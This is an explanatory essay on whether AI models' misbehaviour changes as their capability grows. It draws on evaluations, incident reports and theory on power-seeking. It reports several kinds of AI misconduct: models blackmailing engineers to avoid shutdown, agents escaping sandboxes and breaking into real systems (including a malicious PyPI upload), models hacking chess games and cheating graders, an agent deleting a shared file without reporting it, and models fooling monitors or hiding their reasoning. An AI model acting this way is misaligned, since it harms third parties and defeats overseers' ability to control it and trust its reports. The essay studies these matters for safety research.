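Developers can make a model safer by changing what it can do, what it tends to do or what it has access to. Moonshot chose to reduce capability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material.

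This comparison isolates the effect of the training material fairly well because both figures are for versions of the same model. The effect was modest. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. The remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

The drop matters even less when an attacker has several flaws to try. If exploiting either of two flaws were enough, and the chances of exploiting them were independent and equal to the test scores, the full version would succeed 99.1 percent of the time and the released version 96.4 percent. Similarly, a state that can conquer, buy or negotiate for territory loses less opportunity than it seems to when some of those routes are closed.

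Moonshot's stated purpose was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, which is narrower than making the model harmless. The release scored 81 percent on the same test, below the 85.7 percent that Moonshot reported for an open model from its rival DeepSeek, so it didn't raise that limit.

Developers have good reason to limit capability in an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. People who download the model can retrain it to stop refusing, and they decide what tools and access it gets, so the developer has only a weak influence on propensity and no control over affordances. Users can also try to teach the model the missing skills, but they need suitable data and expertise. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced the cuts to the model's hacking ability along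 with its plan to publish the weights.

For a company that runs its model on its own computers, limiting the model's access may be more practical. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that methods based on capabilities are not yet mature enough to support systematic governance. It proposes paying more attention to where people deploy a system, what it can reach and what it is permitted to do. These are much easier to check than a propensity, because a company can read a list of permissions but has to infer a propensity from samples of behaviour.

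Limits on an AI system's access can fail if the system is capable enough to get around them. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment meant to deny it internet access, and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

### Arguments from inability and from disposition

A developer who wants to show that a model is safe to release can argue that it couldn't cause a certain harm even if it tried (an argument from inability), or that it could but won't (an argument from disposition). If the harm requires both capability and propensity, a sound argument of either kind is enough to rule it out.

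Inability is usually easier to establish because the developer doesn't need to know anything about the model's goals. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm if it were misused or misaligned. This sets willingness to 1 in the earlier formula, so the probability of opportunity becomes an upper limit on the risk. The rule is cautious and will class some well-behaved models as dangerous.

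The argument has to cover what the model could do with help. Shevlane and colleagues note that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a missing capability. When testing OpenAI's GPT-4, ARC Evals (later METR) used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. A model that fails at one step of a plan may still complete the plan by getting a person to do that step.

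Arguments that AI systems are unable to do something also go out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to escape human control, partly because they failed at longer tasks. Escaping control would also require several other capabilities, but if the length of tasks agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, this part of the judgement will need frequent retesting.

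An argument from disposition can still hold as models become more capable if the disposition remains stable, but whether it does is a separate question. The argument also needs much broader evidence. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model that says it doesn't object to being shut down. That statement is little evidence of what the model would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. They recommend testing many situations, including staged opportunities to misbehave, and examining the model's internal workings.

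Developers can also spoil the evidence from tests by training a model to pass them. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars had low emissions during official tests but polluted far more on the road.

The chance that the capability and propensity arguments are both wrong is the product of their separate chances only if their errors are independent. If each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, that product is 1 percent. But a model that recognises tests could hide its skill in capability tests and its bad behaviour in propensity tests. If that is the only way either argument can fail, they fail together, and the chance that both are wrong is still 10 percent.

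### Where the comparison with states breaks down

A state's willingness to expand depends on people who can disagree. President Grant wanted to annex the Dominican Republic in 1870, but the Senate stopped him. An AI model has no comparable group of decision-makers. Its propensities come from training, and its developers cannot fully predict them.

Changing a few words in a model's instructions can also change its propensities. A model may misbehave because of an "at all costs" instruction and stop as soon as someone deletes it. Leaders change their minds too, as Trump did about using force in Greenland, but usually in response to events. A model therefore probably has many propensities to deceive or to seek power, each tied to a type of situation, and it can be misleading to describe them as a single propensity, in the way that a government might have a settled policy.

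Rivals restrain a state by threatening it with losses. It is less clear that threats restrain a model, since training may make it refuse a request whatever the consequences. The sandbagging experiments suggest that expected consequences can affect what models do, but the prospect of restrictions made those models less honest about their abilities.

Misuse of a model requires a person who wants to cause harm and a model that complies. This makes it more like war, which needs both sides to be willing to fight, than like expansion. The model's capability also becomes part of the person's opportunity, so a model with no harmful goals can still make someone dangerous.

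AI systems also differ from governments in scale, since a popular model handles millions of requests a day while a government makes a few decisions about war in a decade. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful in each task of a certain kind, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act in 10,000 tasks is about 63 percent. In this respect, the model is more like a country with many potential rebels than a single cautious government.

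AI researchers have a great advantage over historians because they can keep a model's underlying capability fixed while they look for changes in behaviour. They can copy the model, change one sentence of its instructions and run it a thousand times. Historians cannot rerun 2020 with the same Azerbaijani president, army and territorial claim but without the border clashes that July.

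## Whether AI propensities stay the same as capabilities grow

Testing one model's propensities helps a developer judge a more capable successor only if those propensities stay roughly the same. Some researchers expect them to change because a system that becomes able to take control may also become more willing to do so, which is much the same argument that realists make about states.

### Why many goals could lead to power-seeking

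Suppose an AI system's only goal is to run a profitable online shop. More money, more computing power and freedom from shutdown would all help it, as they would help a system whose goal was to prove theorems or cure a disease. Instrumental convergence is the idea that power is useful for a very wide range of goals.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* summarises others' argument that artificial agents with many different goals will have a motive to seek power, and that humanity will lose control as a result. Such an agent doesn't have to want power for its own sake. While it is weak, it has little chance of gaining much power, so it just does its assigned work. Once it is strong enough, the same goal gives it a reason to take more control than its owners intended, so its willingness grows with its opportunity.

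Some researchers, including Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, have tried to support the argument with theorems. In a toy example, a system can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, there is a 75 percent chance that the system's favourite is one of the three. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99 percent. For most possible goals, therefore, it is better to keep options open.

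### What else the argument needs

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says an AI system "goes rogue" if it seeks power in problematic ways that nobody intended. He argues that some incentive to seek power is not enough for this to happen, and lists prerequisites for the system's agency, motivation and incentives.

To meet the agency prerequisites, a system has to make plans, compare them, stick to one long enough to carry it out, and consider a plan that involves going rogue. A language model may be able to plan without using a plan to produce its output.

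To be motivated to seek power, a system must care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. If a system has ten minutes to finish a coding task, breaking into extra computers might help in principle, but the system may not have time to do it.

An AI meets the incentive prerequisites when going rogue looks better overall than the best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present life (satisfaction) and how much she wants the money if she has to live on the run (ambition). It also depends on how much she minds lying and stealing (inhibition) and how much she fears getting caught (failure aversion).

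A simple formula can combine these factors. If *p* is the probability of success, the system goes rogue when

p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction

Suppose ambition is 10, inhibition is 2, failure aversion is 20 and satisfaction is 3. With even odds of success, the expected value of going rogue is −6, below the satisfaction of 3, so the system behaves. At 90 percent the expected value is 5.2, so the system goes rogue. It switches at about 82 percent. Its motives are the same throughout, like those of a government that attacks only because a larger army has reduced its expected losses.

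If inhibition is 8 instead, the left side can't exceed 2 even when success is certain, so better odds on this path never make the system go rogue. Greater capability could still open another path. For example, a system that strongly avoids lying might find a way to gain control without lying.

Much of the older literature assumed a superintelligent system with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could take over the world. Carlsmith points out that this assumption greatly simplifies the argument. If takeover is very easy and the system has many ways to do it, the risk of failure hardly matters and the system can probably find a path that its inhibitions allow. It then only needs to prefer the results of takeover to its best alternative. Without that advantage, the argument depends on the details of what the system wants and what it could lose.

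Carlsmith expects future AI agents to meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, or something close to them, because companies want systems that can carry out long projects on their own. It is much less clear whether they will meet the incentive prerequisites. Other AI systems could make a takeover harder, just as strong neighbours limit a state's opportunity to expand, but this protection fails if those systems go rogue as well.

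### Replies to the argument

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the kind of instrumental convergence that the argument depends on. One possible gap is that in the toy example, every ranking of outcomes is equally likely, but developers don't choose a system's goals at random. Training could make shutting down on request one of the system's highest-ranked outcomes. Preferring to stay on is also very different from seizing control of anything.

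In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) objects that the concept may be too vague to have made any real predictions, and that its best interpretation predicts AI behaviour badly. Vagueness is a problem because nobody can refute a claim that systems will seek power under unstated conditions. Carlsmith's prerequisites make the claim more precise, but ambition and inhibition are no easier to measure in a model than willingness is in a government.

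The danger could also come sooner. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) argues that training can give models a tendency to seek power even when it doesn't serve their goals. Such a model might be very good at hacking but bad at judging whether its overall plan could work, so it could do serious damage in a hopeless takeover attempt. If Taylor is right, a low chance of success offers less protection than the formula implies.

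Each side can cite an incident from July 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's agents escaped an offline sandbox during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. They gained unauthorised access because it served a narrow goal, which fits a modest version of instrumental convergence. But seeking a better test score, a short-term goal, is weak evidence of a wish for lasting power. Arepo criticises the use of instrumental convergence to explain the attack.

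### Cheating across model generations

Researchers have much more data on cheating than on attempts to gain lasting power. Cheating here means reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that the task's designer didn't intend. It is a useful test case because models of very different capability have chances to cheat.

One comparison suggests that cheating increases with capability. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program they couldn't beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 percent of 123 runs. The later and more capable o3 hacked it in 88 percent, for example by editing the file that stored the board. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two differed in training as well as ability.

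In another comparison, by contrast, newer models misbehaved less. Anthropic tested whether its models would blackmail an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs. *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

In a broader set of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden string of characters without leaving a defined area or breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models didn't do so consistently more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. It counted attempts with an automated monitor that can miss some,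 so the true rates may be higher. If the monitor misses a larger share of more capable models' attempts, it could also hide an upward trend.

A steady rate of cheating is only partly reassuring, because AISI warns that more capable models may find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect. In one exercise that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

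Greater capability can raise or lower how often a model cheats, even if its readiness to cheat stays the same. It can raise the rate because a more capable model finds more shortcuts. Suppose a model takes 20 percent of the shortcuts it finds. If it finds one in 10 percent of tasks, it cheats in 2 percent of tasks. If its successor takes the same share but finds a shortcut in 60 percent of tasks, it cheats in 12 percent.

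A more capable model also needs shortcuts less often. If a model solves 40 percent of its tasks honestly and cheats on a fifth of the rest, it cheats on 12 percent of all tasks. If its successor solves 90 percent honestly and cheats on half of the rest, it cheats on only 5 percent. The overall rate falls by more than half, even though the newer model is much more likely to cheat when it can't solve a task honestly.

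Researchers can reduce this confusion by separately measuring whether a model is able to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compares two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, both trained on examples of cheating. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, each model found about 35 percent of them across 13 new types. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5 percent. Since the models were about equally able to find exploits, this gap is good evidence that their propensities differ. GPT-OSS, which cheated more, has fewer parameters than Qwen.

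Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and auditors checked all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate was 33.0 percent when the instructions had no warning against cheating, and 8.5 percent when they included a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. The strictest prompt did not work on every model, and stricter wording made four of them cheat more.

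This study also shows how propensity can distort measures of capability. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. The raw pass rate therefore partly measures cheating, so a researcher who plotted cheating against it would not be comparing cheating with capability alone.

### Comparing developers

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

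| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The more capable models in the top rows appear more honest, but their developers used different training data, methods and amounts of alignment training, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the difference is due to capability.

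An invented example shows how misleading the comparison could be. Developer A's two models score 80 and 90 on a capability test and cheat in 2 and 4 percent of runs. Developer B's models score 50 and 60 and cheat in 30 and 40 percent. Across all four models, the more capable pair cheats far less, even though each developer's more capable model cheats more than its other one.

Comparing models from one developer removes some of these differences. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so newer models do not always cheat more. But a company usually changes its alignment training and its models' capability at the same time. Even where cheating fell, greater capability could have increased it while better training reduced it by more. Google's results also vary within a generation. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of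 runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

The small differences near the top of the table may be partly due to chance. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. An average can also hide a serious problem in one situation. A model that cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 percent.

### The break-ins of 2026

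Incidents that go beyond the intended limits of a test are harder to count but more revealing about opportunity. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. They also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public models.

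Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened without the accidental connection. The models also needed ability. When Claude Mythos 5 couldn't get a phone number to register an email address, it found a disposable email service. It then uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

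Access and ability don't explain why the models went ahead. To study disposition, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models partway through the original runs and changed the evidence available to them.

| Model | What it did | Its stated view of the target | What the reruns found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded the malicious package | A simulation | It stopped only when the evidence of a real target was unambiguous |
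| Internal research model | Broke into other people's accounts, then stopped | A copy of the internet, then real | It usually continued the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a real company's user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often after clues that it had no permission |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had described three of the cases earlier, in July. At the time, the company thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models had kept describing the internet as a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they had done. The reruns are better evidence than the models' own explanations because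 they show what changed the behaviour. METR is also investigating, which matters because Anthropic was judging its own products.

The number of incidents is a poor measure of propensity. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six of them, or about one in 23,500. It is unclear how many runs gave the model both a working route to an outside system and a reason to use it. The models would have broken in 75 percent of the time if there were eight such runs, and 0.1 percent of the time if there were 6,000.

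Anthropic therefore built simulated versions of the exercises. In one of them, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is some evidence that a developer can reduce a dangerous propensity from one version to the next. Anthropic thinks changes in training caused the drop, but couldn't find a single root cause of the original behaviour.

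Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate AISI test in which the testers gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not by accident, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### How far alignment training carries over

Developers hope that good behaviour trained in some situations will carry over to others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the blackmail test and similar fictional dilemmas.

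Their results suggest that explaining reasons works better than showing correct answers. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training a model on good responses cut its blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 percent. The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens (small pieces of text) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test.

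Training on advice is a more convincing success because it differs so much from the test, in which the AI has to act in a dilemma of its own rather than comment on a person's. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits, which is what we would expect if the model had learned to handle one kind of story.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, which show that some training can carry over to some very different situations, because Lindsey is describing what often happens across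 a much wider range of training.

The break-ins support Lindsey's caution. The fourth and last to come to light happened in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered other organisations' systems. By then, Anthropic's models had stopped blackmailing fictional engineers in tests. The early version may have lacked some of the final model's training, but a perfect score on the blackmail test clearly did not show that a model wouldn't hack.

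The same alignment training can also have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discussed a specification of how they should behave. Two models could then come out of identical alignment training with different values, depending on which specification the documents had described. A developer who reuses last year's alignment training on a new model therefore can't assume it will have the same effect.

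### What a clean test record shows

If an AI system does not misbehave in 1,000 independent runs, the 95 percent upper bound on its true rate of misbehaviour is still about 0.3 percent. This bound is the rate *r* that solves (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05. For large numbers of runs, it is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so a tester who wants to rule out a rate above one in a million needs about 3 million runs without misbehaviour.

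The bound is weaker if the runs are not independent. Suppose a tester runs 25 scenarios 40 times each, and a model always does the same thing in a given scenario. The 1,000 runs then count as only 25 observations. If the tester drew those scenarios at random from the tasks of interest, the upper bound is about 11 percent.

The bound also covers only the conditions in the test. If 1 percent of a model's real tasks offer an opportunity that no test included, the 1,000 clean runs put no limit on its behaviour in those tasks, and it could misbehave in all of them. The upper bound across all its tasks is then 0.99 × 0.3 percent plus 1 percent, or about 1.3 percent. As models become more capable, people are likely to give them more access and longer projects, which makes the untested share larger.

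A clean record can also reflect a lack of skill, so it may not show that a model is unwilling to misbehave. Suppose a model has a workable way to escape its sandbox in only 1 percent of test runs. If testing shows that it escapes in at most 0.3 percent of all runs, it could still escape up to 30 percent of the time when it can. A successor that is just as willing, but able to escape in half of all runs, would then escape in up to 15 percent of them.

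Tests can also understate how often a model misbehaves if it can recognise them. Suppose a model recognises 95 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 2 percent of the rest. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.1 percent. If it never mistakes real work for a test, it will misbehave in 2 percent of real tasks. Running more tests would only make the 0.1 percent estimate more precise.

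Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In Anthropic's simulated break-ins, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They were right, so their 30 percent rate of harmful actions may overstate how often they would act this way against a real company. But Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings a simulation when they were real, so such statements are weak evidence that a model would hold back in a real environment.

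Testers can't fully rely on a model's written reasoning. AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning and, when asked about it afterwards, described it as wrong less than half the time. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the target was simulated. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so it may be harder to tell whether a more capable model has recognised a test.

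### What would justify extrapolation

The most direct evidence would come from a series of models that differ in capability and as little else as possible. A developer could train models of several sizes with the same data and alignment training, then measure each model's ability to misbehave separately from how often it does. If the rate of misbehavior among models that are able to misbehave stays flat over a large range of capability, it is reasonable to expect the same rate in slightly more capable models. A single pair of models, or a series in which the training also changed, would be much weaker evidence.

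This evidence would be stronger if, before testing a new model, researchers wrote down how often they expected the behaviour to occur in situations they hadn't used before. Several correct predictions in a row would show that they understand what drives the behaviour. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal how severely misaligned Mythos 5 was. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated.

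The hardest step is predicting how a system will act on dangerous opportunities from how it acts on harmless ones. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a "dangerous input" if going rogue successfully is a real option there. Developers can't safely give a system that option to see what it does. They have to train and test it on safe inputs, and then have good reason to think that its behaviour will carry over to dangerous ones. Staged opportunities help with this only if the system can't tell them from real ones.

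Examining a model's internal activity could help, because a model that behaves well because it recognises a test might process the situation differently from one that would behave well anyway. Interpretability researchers can translate some of this activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Knowing why a behaviour occurs would also help. If adding one kind of training repeatedly removes recklessness in models of different sizes, a developer has more reason to expect the same result in the next model than a low recklessness score alone would give.

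Developers can also make each extrapolation smaller by expanding a system's options gradually. Carlsmith recommends shaping a system's options as well as its motivations, just as people prevent theft both by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. A company could let an AI agent spend $100 without approval, check thousands of its purchases, and only then raise the limit to $1,000. Good behaviour under the $100 limit is fairly good evidence of how the agent would behave under the $1,000 limit, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave with control of all the company's accounts.
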